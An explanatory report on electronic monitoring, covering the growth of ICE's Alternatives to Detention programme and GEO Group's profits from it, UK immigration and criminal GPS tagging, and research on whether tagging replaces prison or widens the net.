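ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has run a monitoring programme called Alternatives to Detention since 2004. Many of the people in it are waiting for an immigration court to decide whether they can stay in the country. Others have lost their case but have not yet left. None of them is in it as part of a criminal sentence. A single contractor, BI, operates the programme for ICE. BI is the dairy-cow firm that bought Michael Goss's tagging company, and it is now owned by GEO Group, one of the largest private prison operators in the US.

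Monitoring of immigrants has spread in all three directions. A device that courts had used on offenders gained a new purpose in civil cases. The number of people monitored grew to more than 370,000, and after it had fallen by half, ICE began moving people from a phone app to GPS tags.

### Monitoring without a sentence

Deportation is a civil matter in the US, so the government does not have to provide a lawyer. The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring* explains that immigration detention is legally meant to make sure people attend their hearings, not to punish them.

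A judge or a prison release authority imposes the tag in a criminal case, but in an immigration case an ICE officer decides whether to enrol someone and which technology they will use. Adults released from custody are generally eligible if they are in deportation proceedings or have a final order to leave. ICE says its officers consider each person's criminal and immigration history, family and community ties, caring responsibilities and medical needs. The same officers can later tighten or relax the monitoring.

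Unlike someone serving a sentence, a person in an immigration case also doesn't know when the tag will come off, because the case has no fixed length. In 2024 the Amica Center, a legal aid group in Washington, found that at some ICE field offices people had spent more than two years in the programme on average.

ICE says participants have consented. But in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*, the researcher Austin Kocher argues that people cannot freely agree to monitoring when ICE chooses the device and they fear harsher treatment if they object.

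### Was it an alternative to detention?

If monitoring had mainly replaced detention, the number of people in detention should have fallen as the programme grew. It rose instead:

| Date | In detention | Monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2004 | 21,928 (daily average) | Programme begins |
| Fiscal year 2015 | More than 28,000 (daily average) | More than 30,000 over the year |
| March 2024 | 39,111 | 184,038 |
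| August 2026 | Almost 66,000 | About 184,000 |

The first two rows come from The Nation. The 2024 figures are from TRAC's *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024). TRAC is a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains and analyses government records. For August 2026, the detention figure is TRAC's count, as reported in Michigan Public's *Private prisons announce $1.4 billion in revenue as immigration detentions climb* (2026), and the monitoring figure is the one GEO Group (2026) gave investors. Detention has kept rising since then. Wriston and Barragán (2026) report in *GEO Group pursues more detention facility sales to ICE* that GEO's chairman, George Zoley, put it at 73,000 in November 2026.

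The monitoring budget rose from $28 million in 2006 to $475 million in 2021, while the detention budget rose from $1 billion to $2.8 billion, according to a letter from 25 Democratic members of Congress described in The Nation.

These totals don't settle the matter, because detention might have grown even faster without the programme. Under President Biden, monitoring also expanded for a period while detention fell. At the time, an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, said the government lacked the capacity to detain everyone. Some of the people enrolled then might otherwise have been detained.

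But most people in immigration proceedings are neither detained nor monitored. In October 2024, ICE was overseeing about 7.6 million people outside detention, and just over 179,000 of them (2.4%) were in the programme. For a typical one of those 7.6 million people, the alternative to monitoring was usually release without a device. Kocher notes that ICE has described the programme as an alternative to unsupervised release.

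An immigration judge ordered the release of a man known as N.N. on payment of a bond, with no other conditions. According to RFK Human Rights, a legal advocacy group, ICE did not appeal, but called him in for an appointment after his release and fitted an ankle tag. He has to keep still for 30 to 50 minutes a day while it charges. The tag did not spare him any detention, since the judge had already ordered his release without one, so this is the kind of net-widening Cohen called thinning the mesh.

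### The app and the peak of 2022

Zhang and colleagues counted 103,900 people under ICE monitoring in 2021. The number then more than tripled as the Biden administration enrolled people who had recently crossed the border. It peaked near the end of 2022 at about 375,000 according to Kocher, or 378,000 according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*.

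Nearly 300,000 of those people were using SmartLINK, the app that takes a selfie and may record a single location at each check-in, whereas a GPS tag records the wearer's movements all day. The combined total is a fair count of the people ICE was checking on, but a poor guide to how closely it was watching them. The number of people wearing ankle tags was close to its lowest when the total was at its highest, and by June 2023 it was only about 4,000.

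The total fell quickly as ICE took people off the app. It has stayed around 180,000 since mid-2023 and was about 183,000 when the Post published its report in July 2025.

### Wrong figures from the contractor

In 2022, ICE's own statistics showed the opposite, with the number of people wearing ankle tags rising from 16,444 in July to nearly 41,000 at the end of September and 56,805 in early December. After Kocher published an analysis of this apparent surge, DHS told him that ICE had miscalculated and that the real number was closer to 8,000.

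TRAC then used a freedom of information request to get the file that BI had sent to ICE at the end of September 2022, which listed every participant. TRAC (2023) found that ICE's published figures matched this file exactly, both nationally and office by office. The errors were therefore already in the contractor's data, and ICE did not catch them before publishing.

The mistake also mattered financially, because ICE pays almost three times as much for an ankle tag as for the app. TRAC compared the original report with the corrected one and found that about one in nine of the people BI had listed as monitored had no monitoring technology, and ICE owed nothing for them. TRAC calculated that the errors had apparently inflated the payments due to BI by 31%, but it did not have the billing records to show what ICE actually paid.

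Kocher says ICE refused to publish corrected figures for the affected months. Those months run up to the peak, so the peak is best treated as approximate. The Nation's article, written before the correction, gives a figure of 41,000 ankle tags.

### The memo of June 2025

On 9 June 2025 Dawnisha Helland, an acting assistant director at ICE, sent staff new instructions. If officers were not going to arrest someone who reported to them, they should "escalate their supervision level to GPS ankle monitors whenever possible". Pregnant women would wear a GPS device on the wrist instead.

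The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*, which draws on a later court complaint, lists two further instructions. Officers could no longer release people under two common types of order without some form of technology, and people with a final removal order would have to check in in person instead of remotely.

A federal watchdog found in 2022 that ICE generally moved people to lighter monitoring if they complied. But under the new policy, lawyers reported, ICE was putting tags on people who had complied for years. One was an asylum seeker in Washington who had attended every check-in for five years, according to Medill on the Hill, a student news service at Northwestern University. Her lawyer said she lost at least one job after ICE fitted the tag.

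After the memo, the number of people wearing ankle tags more than doubled. It rose from about 24,000 at the time of the memo to roughly 42,000 by February 2026. ICE counted 53,192 on 11 July 2026, according to *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026), and GEO put the figure at about 54,000 in August. The total number of people in the programme hardly changed, so the share wearing an ankle tag rose from 13% to 29%. Meanwhile, the number of people using the app fell from about 154,000 in mid-2025 to fewer than 135,000 by February 2026, according to GEO Group's *GEO Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

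Estimates of this growth depend on the starting point. GEO says the number rose from 17,000 in early 2025, which would mean it more than tripled. ICE's first count under the second Trump administration was 20,012, and the Post's figures also imply about 20,000 in January 2025. From that baseline, the number rose to about 2.7 times as many. It has slightly more than doubled since the June 2025 memo, when 24,000 people were wearing tags. The court complaint says the number has nearly tripled since the memo, but that fits GEO's figure of 17,000 better.

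The number of ankle tags had already risen before the memo, from about 4,000 in June 2023 to 17,796 in March 2024, under Biden. In 2025, ICE made the tag the default.

ICE also tagged new people. In late July 2026, hundreds of Haitians in Ohio received letters telling them to report to an office in Cincinnati with their immigration documents, and many left wearing an ankle tag. They had been living in the US under Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis stay and work legally. The administration has ended that status for Haitians.

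The purpose of the tags appears to be shifting too. An ICE spokeswoman told the Post that they were an "enforcement tool" for ensuring compliance with immigration law. Evan Benz, a lawyer at the Amica Center, says ICE has used the tags to find people at home and detain them, sometimes after asking them to come outside because of a supposed fault with the device. In Scripps News's *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, a DHS spokesman says anyone worried about wearing one should accept $3,000 and a free flight home. Helping ICE to deport people goes well beyond getting them to court, though it is not an entirely new use, because the programme already covered people with final removal orders.

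### What the contractor earns

GEO makes more money when ICE moves someone from the app to a tag. According to Kocher, ICE paid $0.96 a day for each person on the app in 2025 and $2.74 for each ankle tag. At those prices, moving 30,000 people from the app to tags would cost ICE about $53,000 more a day, or $19 million more a year. The real increase may differ, because BI has a new contract.

BI won that contract in September 2025 at an initial value of $1.02 billion, and Scripps News reports that ICE has so far committed $228.5 million of it. GEO Group (2025) told investors that the contract included prices for monitoring 361,000 people in the first year and 465,000 in the second. Bloomberg Government's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025) reports that the company predicted ICE would reach 465,000 within two years. By August 2026 the number of people monitored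 was still 184,000.

GEO still did well, and Zoley told investors that revenue and earnings from the contract would keep rising even if the number of participants stayed the same. He said this was because ICE was choosing more expensive devices and assigning more people to case managers, the contractor's staff who supervise participants. Bloomberg Government describes tags and similar devices as GEO's highest-margin business.

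ICE's acting director, David Venturella, is a former GEO executive, and the White House border czar, Tom Homan, was once a paid consultant for the company. Venturella has told lawmakers he sold his GEO shares, and the White House says Homan stays out of contract decisions. Lawyers challenging the memo believe profit is the reason for it. DHS denies this and says tags let officers track people more accurately than the app. The price difference means GEO benefits from the policy, but that does not establish why ICE adopted it.

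### The government's case

ICE makes two main arguments for the programme: that it costs much less than detention and that it gets more people to court.

Monitoring costs less than $4.20 per person per day, against about $152 for detention. At those rates, two years of monitoring would cost about as much as 20 days of detention. But the government saves money only if it would otherwise have detained the person. Monitoring someone it would have released without a device is an extra expense, and so is replacing the app with a tag.

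The evidence on attendance is weaker. The American Immigration Council, an immigrant rights group, found that 83% of immigrants outside detention, and 96% of those with lawyers, attended all their hearings between 2008 and 2018. Most of them were probably not being monitored, since the programme was small in those years. Law360's *ABA Report Says Electronic Monitoring Of Migrants Is Punitive* reports that the Vera Institute found 98% of the clients it represented kept coming to court after their release. These results suggest that most people attend without a tag, particularly if they have a lawyer. However, people who find lawyers may also have stronger cases and more reason to turn up.

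A 2021 study from Cardozo School of Law found that 98% of immigrants released without ankle tags attended all their hearings and check-ins, compared with 93% of those who wore them. Critics cite this as a sign that tags may be counterproductive. However, ICE says it considers people's history when it assigns a device. If officers tagged the people they thought most likely to abscond, those people might have attended even less often without a tag.

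A fairer test would compare similar people at different ICE offices, which vary widely in how often they use tags, for reasons that lawyers say are unclear. In 2024 the Chicago office used ankle tags at more than four times the national rate, and by early 2026 the Washington office had the most wearers. If tags improve attendance, attendance should be higher at offices that use them more, once researchers allow for differences in the people each office handles.

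### The lawsuit over the memo

ICE never announced the policy. The public learned of it from the Post, and the Amica Center had to sue for the text under freedom of information law. ICE first said it would put the memo on its website, then said it could not during a government shutdown.

On 26 June 2026 the Amica Center, the Robert & Ethel Kennedy Human Rights Center and a private law firm filed a class action, *M.O. v. Helland*, in the federal district court in Washington. They argue that immigration law, ICE's regulations and decades of the agency's policy require officers to assess each person individually. They say a blanket rule violates those requirements, the law on how agencies make decisions, and the constitutional right to due process.

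Amica Center's *Lawsuit Targets New ICE Rule Causing Widespread Harm Through GPS Monitoring* (2026) describes a lawsuit brought mostly by working mothers. The lawyers say the rule covers even people whom ICE has already judged neither dangerous nor likely to abscond. They want the court to strike it down and restore case-by-case decisions.

ICE says that officers still decide each case individually. But it seems unlikely that so many people in a stable population became riskier within a year, which suggests that a general rule drove the increase. Officers were not tagging everyone, however, as about 130,000 people in the programme still had no ankle tag in August 2026. That may reflect officers' discretion or a shortage of equipment. In 2025 the Post reported that much of BI's stock was old and in poor condition, and that ICE was looking for other suppliers.

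The case was still open in late September 2026, and no ruling on the memo had been reported. Courts have ruled on narrower questions. In November 2025, in *N-N- v. McShane*, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that ICE had violated due process by putting an ankle tag on someone released under an immigration judge's bond order. That reasoning applies to people whose release conditions a judge has already set, but many people in the programme have never had a bond hearing.

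### Immigration tagging in the UK

The UK expanded immigration tagging through the Immigration Act 2016, which included a duty to tag people on immigration bail who were facing deportation, unless tagging would be impractical or would breach their human rights. The duty took effect in August 2021, when the Home Office also began using GPS tags. It applied mainly to foreign nationals with criminal convictions, many of whom had already finished their sentences.

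In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot that extended GPS tagging to asylum seekers who had arrived by small boat or other irregular routes, including people with no convictions. British courts and the data protection regulator later ruled against parts of the Home Office's GPS tagging, but the practice continued.

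## How did monitoring grow more intense for each wearer?

The Home Office monitored people facing deportation with radio-frequency tags for years before it began GPS tagging in 2021, according to its *Equality impact assessment* of the change. Courts and prisons have also moved away from these home tags. England and Wales used only radio-frequency tags when tagging began there in 1999, but by June 2026 just 8,241 people, about 30% of those monitored, had one, according to Solicitor News.

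### One week of records

Suppose someone with a 7pm to 7am curfew leaves home once a day for work. In a week, a radio-frequency tag logs seven departures and seven returns. A GPS tag logs far more. According to Privacy International's *PI submission on the GPS Tracking of Migrants in the UK*, the Home Office's GPS tags collect the wearer's location every minute, day and night.

| Device | What it records | Arithmetic | Records in a week |
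|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency tag | Leaving and returning home | 2 × 7 | 14 |
| Alcohol tag | Alcohol in sweat, every 30 minutes | 48 × 7 | 336 |
| GPS tag | Location, every minute | 60 × 24 × 7 | 10,080 |
| Phone app, weekly check-in | A selfie and perhaps a location | 1 × 1 | 1 selfie, up to 1 location |
| Phone app, daily check-in | A selfie and perhaps a location | 1 × 7 | 7 selfies, up to 7 locations |

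The GPS total is 720 times the home tag's, but it is a maximum because tags sometimes lose their signal. The app figures are based on the design of ICE's SmartLINK and depend entirely on how often officials schedule check-ins.

These totals do not measure how much each record reveals. A few dozen GPS points can show that the wearer visited a clinic, a mosque or a former partner. The alcohol tag's readings describe the wearer's body. A selfie lets software check the phone user's identity, which an ankle tag can't do.

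Since November 2022 the Home Office has also used devices that collect both a person's location and their fingerprint. *Constantly on Edge* (2023), a report on immigration tagging, describes them as fingerprint scanners with GPS that people carry instead of wearing. The Ministry of Justice counts their users in its GPS figures, so those figures include some people who don't wear an ankle tag.

### The written rules

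In *Punitive Surveillance* (2022), the legal scholar Kate Weisburd looked at what American agencies require of people on monitors. She and her research assistants asked agencies in all 50 states for their monitoring rules, internal policies, general conditions of supervision and contracts with companies. They obtained 247 records from 101 agencies, covering 43 states and Washington, D.C.

People on monitors had to follow between six and 58 rules, compared with about a dozen standard rules for people on probation or parole without a monitor. Some were vague, such as one to "abandon evil associates and ways". Others governed family life. In Mississippi, people on monitors needed the corrections department's approval to marry.

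In most places, people on monitors were under house arrest and needed permission to go out. Where the records included the procedure for getting permission, people had to ask at least 24 to 48 hours ahead. In Louisville, Kentucky, people confined to their homes could not step onto the porch or take out the rubbish. Lake County, Illinois, required people to take the most direct route to an approved place and make no other stops.

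Explicit rules on searching phones and other devices were much rarer. Six agencies in five states had them, and only one of the six required officers to have reasonable suspicion first. These figures probably understate how many people are affected, because most people on monitors are also subject to the general search conditions for anyone on probation, parole or pretrial release.

None of the records Weisburd reviewed limited how officials could use location data. Few agencies told wearers that the agency stored the data or might share it with the police. At least 13 agencies used ankle monitors that could beep or carry a two-way conversation, and news reports suggest that staff could use some of them to listen in without consent.

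Agencies in 23 states charged people for their own monitoring. Fees ranged from $1.50 to $47 a day, and some agencies also charged $25 to $300 for installation. Agencies in 14 states had some procedure to assess whether a person could afford the fees, but getting a reduction was not straightforward.

*Electronic Prisons* (Weisburd, Bhadha and colleagues, 2021) had already concluded from this research that tagging is "an alternative form of incarceration". The records support the narrower claim that many programmes restrict much more than location. Weisburd acknowledges that the records can't show how strictly officers apply the rules, and that the sample over-represents agencies that answered requests.

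### More rules, more breaches

Each added rule gives the wearer another way to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 99.9% chance of keeping any given rule on any given day, and that one lapse does not make another more likely. With six rules, the chance of getting through 30 days without a lapse is 84% (0.999^180). With 58 rules, it is 18% (0.999^1,740). Real rules vary in difficulty, but even a careful person will struggle to keep dozens of them for months.

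Closer monitoring also exposes lapses that officials would once have missed. A GPS tag can show that someone stopped at a friend's house on the way home from work. The equipment also adds duties. Many American agencies require wearers to charge it for two to four hours a day, and agencies in seven states forbid them to do so while they sleep.

A breach can lead to prison because the wearer's freedom is conditional. Someone released on licence is still serving a sentence, so the authorities can recall them to prison for breaking a condition, without a new conviction. A court can likewise remand a defendant who breaks bail. In Washington, D.C., failing to keep an ankle monitor charged is itself a crime. Dholakia (2024) reports in *Electronic Monitoring Is an Extension of Mass Incarceration* that a man in Michigan went to prison because his monitor wouldn't hold a charge. Most of the policies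 Weisburd reviewed did not explain which breaches could lead to custody, and only a small fraction told people how to contest a breach.

Closer monitoring does not always send more people back to prison, however. *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025) examined a scheme in England and Wales that puts GPS tags on people released after burglary, theft or robbery. The study compared 626 tagged people with 626 similar people from areas outside the scheme. Within a year, the authorities had recalled 62.6% of the tagged group and 62.0% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The two groups also received about the same number of formal warnings. One possible reason is that the scheme mainly records people's movements. They must wear and charge a tag, but the scheme does not in itself confine them to their homes, whereas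 many American programmes do.

### Matching tags with crime scenes

*Process Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Yates, McAlonan and Omoruyi, 2025) describes how the scheme matches wearers' movements with reported crimes. Police send the place and estimated time of a burglary, robbery or similar theft to a Ministry of Justice unit. Software searches the location records of everyone in the scheme and reports a match if a tag registered at least two consecutive points within 100 metres of the crime during the period when the crime might have happened, which can be up to 12 hours. Staff check the match before they alert the police. The radius was originally 150 metres, but the ministry reduced it after five months because so many alerts needed no further action.

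By the end of 2024, police had submitted 1,204,761 crimes for searching. The software found 68,474 matches, from which staff produced 31,963 alerts. An alert can name several people. Sinclair and McAlonan write that under 1% of searches led to an alert, but their totals give 2.7%. Police attributed 237 charges or court summonses to the alerts, and 163 of these had ended in conviction. That is one conviction for about every 7,400 searches, and under 1% of all convictions for these crimes in the areas involved.

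Even those figures may overstate what matching achieved. Police had credited the scheme with some prosecutions of people who were not in it, and nobody knows how many of the other prosecutions would have succeeded on other evidence.

The estimate that the scheme prevented 16,000 arrests is also shaky. Sinclair and McAlonan derived it by comparing changes in arrests between police areas inside and outside the scheme. This assumes that arrests would have followed the same trend in both without the scheme, which was not quite true in earlier years, and the baseline year fell during the pandemic. The result is also large for a group with about 3,360 completed tagging orders, since it implies nearly five avoided arrests per order.

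The strongest result was that 26.2% of 500 tagged men committed another proven offence within a year of release, compared with 33.2% of a matched group. The tagged men also committed a third fewer offences on average. The evaluators matched the groups on many characteristics but could not account for everything that might have affected the outcome. They also could not tell whether checking the men's locations against reported crimes deterred them, or whether wearing a tag and being supervised by someone who could see their movements would have been enough.

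The scheme's legal basis is a 2021 order that allows compulsory tagging of people who meet set criteria, including their offence, their sentence and the area where they will live. An earlier London pilot was more selective. According to the Greater London Authority, it matched the movements only of people assessed as at least 50% likely to reoffend within two years.

Some people were tagged even though they did not meet the criteria. Officials checked a random sample of 195 orders and found that 12 were invalid. They could not tell whether another 39 were valid. They also checked 109 orders linked to a charge or summons and found that 14 of the wearers should not have been in the scheme. Seven of those 14 had been convicted again by May 2024, although it is unclear how much the courts relied on location data. The probation service has since begun checking every new order.

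Police can also ask for a particular person's location history outside the routine matching. Under data protection law, they must explain why they need it, and staff must reject requests that are too broad. In 2023 and 2024, staff accepted 462 of 607 requests about people in the scheme.

In the United States, the legal basis varies by place and often rests on conditions that wearers sign. A North Carolina statute allows officials to compare wearers' movements with reported crimes. Defendants awaiting trial in Washington, D.C., must agree to let the pretrial agency give police their tracking data for investigations. Police in Los Angeles can access location data, and Denver treats adults' GPS records as open to anyone who asks, for any reason. Courts have limited some GPS tracking, but Weisburd thinks sharing with the police is probably common even where agencies' records do not mention it.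 She found no policy that required an agency to measure whether monitoring worked, so there is little American evidence to compare with the English figures.

Immigration officials have used location data to find people as well as to investigate crimes. The digital rights group EFF cites a document showing that an office in Manassas, Virginia, shared such data with ICE, which arrested 40 people. Other documents suggest that ICE may keep data from its monitoring programme for up to 75 years.

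### Automated and remote checks

Probation staff spent an estimated 140,000 hours on the first three years of the English matching scheme, or roughly 42 hours for each completed order. Almost 80% of that time went on reviewing location records. Some officers told Yates and colleagues that software could do this work. Software can match wearers' locations to reported crimes, but official guidance prohibits automated assessment of their movements, so a person has to judge what those movements mean.

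Remote checks remove a practical limit on how often officials can test someone. Dholakia describes an American court that ordered a person to take random breath tests five times a day, using a phone app and a portable breathalyser. Missing the 30-minute window for any test counted as a positive result. No officer could have visited five times a day. In the English video check-in pilot, too, more frequent check-ins would not necessarily need many more staff.

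Experts at a meeting chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser found mixed evidence on whether tagging and data-based risk assessment change behaviour, according to the Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026). They found better evidence for apps and chatbots that help people tackle addiction or take responsibility for themselves, as long as these tools supported the relationship with a probation officer rather than replaced it. They also advised officials to decide what they want to achieve before choosing a technology.

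The paper came out in October 2026, but the meeting took place in October 2024, so it doesn't assess the latest pilots. It also isn't government policy. Still, its findings give little support to replacing staff with automated checks. They better support something closer to the help and encouragement that the Schwitzgebels had in mind.

### Can closer monitoring mean fewer restrictions?

Supporters of GPS tags can argue that a more detailed record lets officials restrict people less. A radio-frequency tag can confirm only that someone is at home, so a court that wants to know where they are has to order them to stay there. With a GPS tag, the court can ban them from the streets around a victim's house and leave the rest of the city open. An officer can let them travel to work and check that they arrived.

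Craig Caudill, whom Dholakia interviewed, left a Texas prison in 2021 facing 18 months of GPS monitoring. At first he could shop for groceries for one hour a week and had to submit his schedule for approval every two weeks. His parole officer later let him go to the gym, attend interviews at short notice and take a job as a truck driver.

But officials don't have to relax any restrictions when they use a GPS tag. Milwaukee's manual for its GPS programme allowed one hour a week for groceries, two for the laundromat and four for church. People there were tracked in detail and also kept under house arrest, which the tracking might have made unnecessary. Caudill had gained enough freedom to drive a truck, but still had to wear the tag for the full 18 months.

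The argument for GPS therefore depends on what officials would otherwise have ordered. In its *Enforcement Notice* (2024), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applied a similar test to the Home Office's pilot with asylum seekers and found that the department had not shown less intrusive methods would fail. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Effective Practice* (2026) includes a desk aid that prompts staff to ask whether monitoring is still necessary and proportionate. Staff who took that question seriously could remove a tag, or replace GPS with a simpler device, once a person's circumstances improved.

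### What wearers report

Five people in the English matching scheme told Yates and colleagues that the tag had helped them obey the law, for instance by giving them a reason to avoid people connected with their past offending. They also described discomfort, difficulty hiding the tag in summer and, in some cases, paranoia about constant monitoring. Probation officers had helped recruit the five, and none had been back to prison for breaking their conditions, so the sample probably leaves out people with worse experiences.

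For its *Electronic monitoring briefing* (2025), Nacro, a charity that supports people in the criminal justice system, surveyed 48 people who had experience of tagging. Some valued the structure and accountability a tag gave them, while others said it had stopped them finding work or keeping in touch with their families. Work and family ties both make reoffending less likely, so a tag that interferes with them may undermine its purpose.

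Many complaints concern the device itself. In a 2021 survey cited by Dholakia, one in five people said their monitor had given them electric shocks. Women quoted in Women in Prison's *Does electronic monitoring (tagging) work for women?* (2026) said that tags fitted poorly, didn't work with their clothes and made exercise difficult. One woman's tag rubbed her skin so badly that she had to see a doctor.

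Others describe a fear of being sent back to prison by mistake. Caudill's monitoring company sometimes rang in the middle of the night to ask where he was, after an alert that he had left home or tampered with the tag. James Kilgore, a writer and campaigner who wore a monitor on parole, told The GW Hatchet (*Law professor finds ankle monitors as restrictive as incarceration*, 2021) that on his first night he pictured his parole agent lying across the bed. Families can worry too. A woman named Sarah told Women in Prison that her family grew anxious about where she was as 5pm approached, and panicked whenever someone came to the door.

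## Did tagging replace prison or add to it?

Tagging gives more freedom to people who would otherwise be in prison and less to people who would otherwise be at home without a tag, so whether its growth has done harm depends on how many wearers were in each group. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it by comparing similar people whom the authorities treated differently, or the same courts before and after tags became available. Replacing prison with a tag and adding a tag to probation are different treatments, even with the same device, so a good result for one is not evidence for the other.

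### A worked example

In a hypothetical court system, judges tag 1,000 people in a year. Without tags, they would have sent 400 of them to prison and dealt with the other 600 in the community. Judges later imprison 15% of the 1,000 for breaches. For simplicity, both groups breach at the same rate.

| | Would have gone to prison | Would not have gone to prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
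| Imprisoned for a breach | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Change in the number who go to prison | −340 | +90 | −250 |

The number of people who go to prison falls from 400 to 150, and 600 more people come under close control. A minister who called this an alternative to prison and a critic who called it net-widening would both be right. The 150 includes 90 people who went to prison only because they had a tag.

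In this example, tagging sends fewer people to prison only if the wearers who would otherwise have been imprisoned outnumber those imprisoned for breaches. If judges would have imprisoned only 100 of the 1,000, the same breach rate would raise the number from 100 to 150. But this calculation counts people, not time served. A few weeks in prison for a breach may replace a one-year sentence, so the prison population on a given day could fall even if more people went to prison overall.

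### Compared with what?

An early Canadian evaluation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Electronic Monitoring in Canada*, Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney (1999) compared 262 men on tags in three provinces with 240 prisoners and 30 people on probation without tags. In this quasi-experiment, the researchers did not assign tags at random, so they had to adjust for differences between the groups.

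Within a year of finishing, 26.7% of the tagged men had a new conviction, against 37.9% of the prisoners and 33.3% of the probationers. But the tagged men had scored lower on tests that predict reoffending. Once the researchers allowed for this, the remaining differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. With only 30 probationers, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

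Bonta and colleagues concluded that the programmes tended to widen the net, because many of the men posed so little risk that officials could have managed them safely without tags. This is limited evidence, since it doesn't show what officials would have done if tagging had been unavailable. In British Columbia and Newfoundland, officials chose the men from people already serving prison sentences, so even the low-risk men might otherwise have stayed in prison. Net-widening is more plausible in Saskatchewan, where judges added the tag to a probation order.

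The researchers also reviewed older programmes, which had turned most candidates away. One in Marion County, Indiana, accepted only 216 of the 1,088 people referred to it. Supporters argued that new programmes had to begin with safe cases to win public trust, and could later take people who would otherwise have gone to prison. Pride, Inc., one of the largest American programmes, showed little sign of that shift. Traffic and alcohol offenders made up 94.2% of its participants at the start and 91.7% seven years later. In a Kentucky programme, some offenders refused a tag because they knew the overcrowded jail would soon release them anyway.

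### When tags replaced a prison sentence

The strongest results come from places where a tag replaced a prison sentence. Williams and Weatherburn (2019), in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, examined a scheme in New South Wales, Australia, between 2000 and 2007. Judges first decided whether an offence deserved custody and for how long. If the term was 18 months or less and the offender had no record of violence, the judge could order them to serve it at home on a tag.

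People who got tags probably differed from those who went to prison in ways that court records do not show, such as remorse. To account for this, Williams and Weatherburn relied on how courts assigned cases. Judges rotated between courtrooms according to availability and workload, so it was effectively random whether an offender came before a judge who preferred tags or one who preferred prison. Comparing the people who came before different judges gives an estimate of the tag's effect on offenders whom some judges would have tagged and others would have imprisoned.

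Serving the sentence on a tag cut reoffending within two years from 58% to 42%, and the benefit lasted about five years. The fall was concentrated among people under 30, whose rate dropped from 64% to 21%. It would be unwise to expect so large a drop from other schemes.

Participants in the scheme could leave home only for approved activities, had to avoid alcohol and drugs, saw their supervising officers frequently, and often had to work, train or attend counselling. The estimate therefore compares prison with a demanding programme of which the tag was one part.

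From January 1997, people anywhere in Sweden who were sentenced to three months or less in prison could apply to serve the sentence at home on a tag. *The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families* (Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami, 2024) compares how the later lives of people with these sentences changed after the reform with the change for people sentenced to between four and 12 months, who could not apply. This method removes trends that affected both groups, provided the two groups would have changed in the same way without the reform. Data from before 1997 suggest that they would have.

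The reform reduced the share of eligible people who actually went to prison by about 30 percentage points. It also had these effects over the three years after trial:

| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Arrested again | −4.7% |
| Convicted again | −2.2% |
| Employed | +13.1% |
| Average earnings | +22.1% |

These figures average over everyone who could apply, including those who went to prison anyway. If the whole effect came from the people who avoided prison, the effect on them was more than three times as large. Even so, the fall in reoffending looks small compared with the Australian result, probably partly because the Swedish sentences were so short that prison had less time to do damage. More than half of the Swedes on tags were drunk drivers.

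The gains in work were larger. Participants had to have a job or be looking for one, and in the first year they worked an average of 31.5 hours a week. Grenet and colleagues think the tag helped mainly by making it easier to find a job or change employers, perhaps because it didn't leave a gap in a CV as prison would. They found less support for the idea that prison teaches people to commit crimes. The reform reduced violence and drunk driving, but had no clear effect on crimes that take practice, such as theft and drug dealing.

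The benefits also extended to offenders' children, who were 3.5% more likely to finish compulsory school and earned about a quarter more at 25. The researchers estimate that the gains from higher earnings and less crime were about seven times the savings on prisons.

Grenet and colleagues report similar findings from other countries. In Argentina, where researchers again compared judges with different habits, tagging people instead of holding them before trial cut reoffending within a year by up to 48%. In France, researchers compared courts that received tags at different times and found that tagging cut reoffending by about 10% over five years. A study of prisoners released early on tags in England and Wales also found less reoffending.

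### When tags came on top of supervision

A tag added to probation cannot save someone's job by keeping them out of prison, because they were not going to prison. If the tag reduces crime, it must do so by keeping people at home, making them fear detection or strengthening the rest of the sentence.

*Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2025), a large study for the Ministry of Justice, covers people in England and Wales who began a community order or a suspended prison sentence between April 2016 and March 2017. Brunton-Smith matched people who had a tagged curfew with people on the same type of sentence without one, using their offences, past convictions and other recorded characteristics.

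| Sentence | Tagged | Matched group | Reoffended within a year, tagged | Reoffended within a year, matched group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community order | 10,169 | 9,932 | 40% | 51% |
| Suspended sentence | 5,944 | 5,743 | 32% | 40% |

These are large differences for a home tag that people typically wore for about three months on a community order and four on a suspended sentence. Part of the gap may come from how judges choose who gets a curfew. A curfew needs a settled home, for example, and matching can only account for differences that officials record. The results also combine the effects of the curfew and the tag, so they do not show how much the tag adds to the curfew.

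Brunton-Smith's companion study (2025), which has the same title, separates the time on the tag from the time afterwards, using court convictions from a longer period, 2014 to 2018. During the first 83 days of a community order, the typical length of tagging, 17% of tagged people committed an offence that led to a conviction, compared with 22% of the matched group. In the year after the order ended, the figures were 39% and 38%. The later comparison may slightly understate tagging's benefit, because some people in the matched group could have been in prison for offences committed during the order, and so unable to offend. For suspended sentences, a small benefit persisted, with 30% against 33%.

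The simplest reading is that a curfew tag prevents crime mostly while someone is wearing it. Tagged people were also less likely to breach their sentences and more likely to complete other requirements, such as unpaid work. In the Canadian study, tagged men in Newfoundland were also more likely to stay in a treatment programme than probationers without tags. Among higher-risk men, 31.6% of those who received treatment had a new conviction within a year, against 51.1% of untreated prisoners. But among low-risk men, 32.3% of those treated had a new conviction, against 14.5% of those untreated, possibly because treatment brought them into daily contact with more serious offenders.

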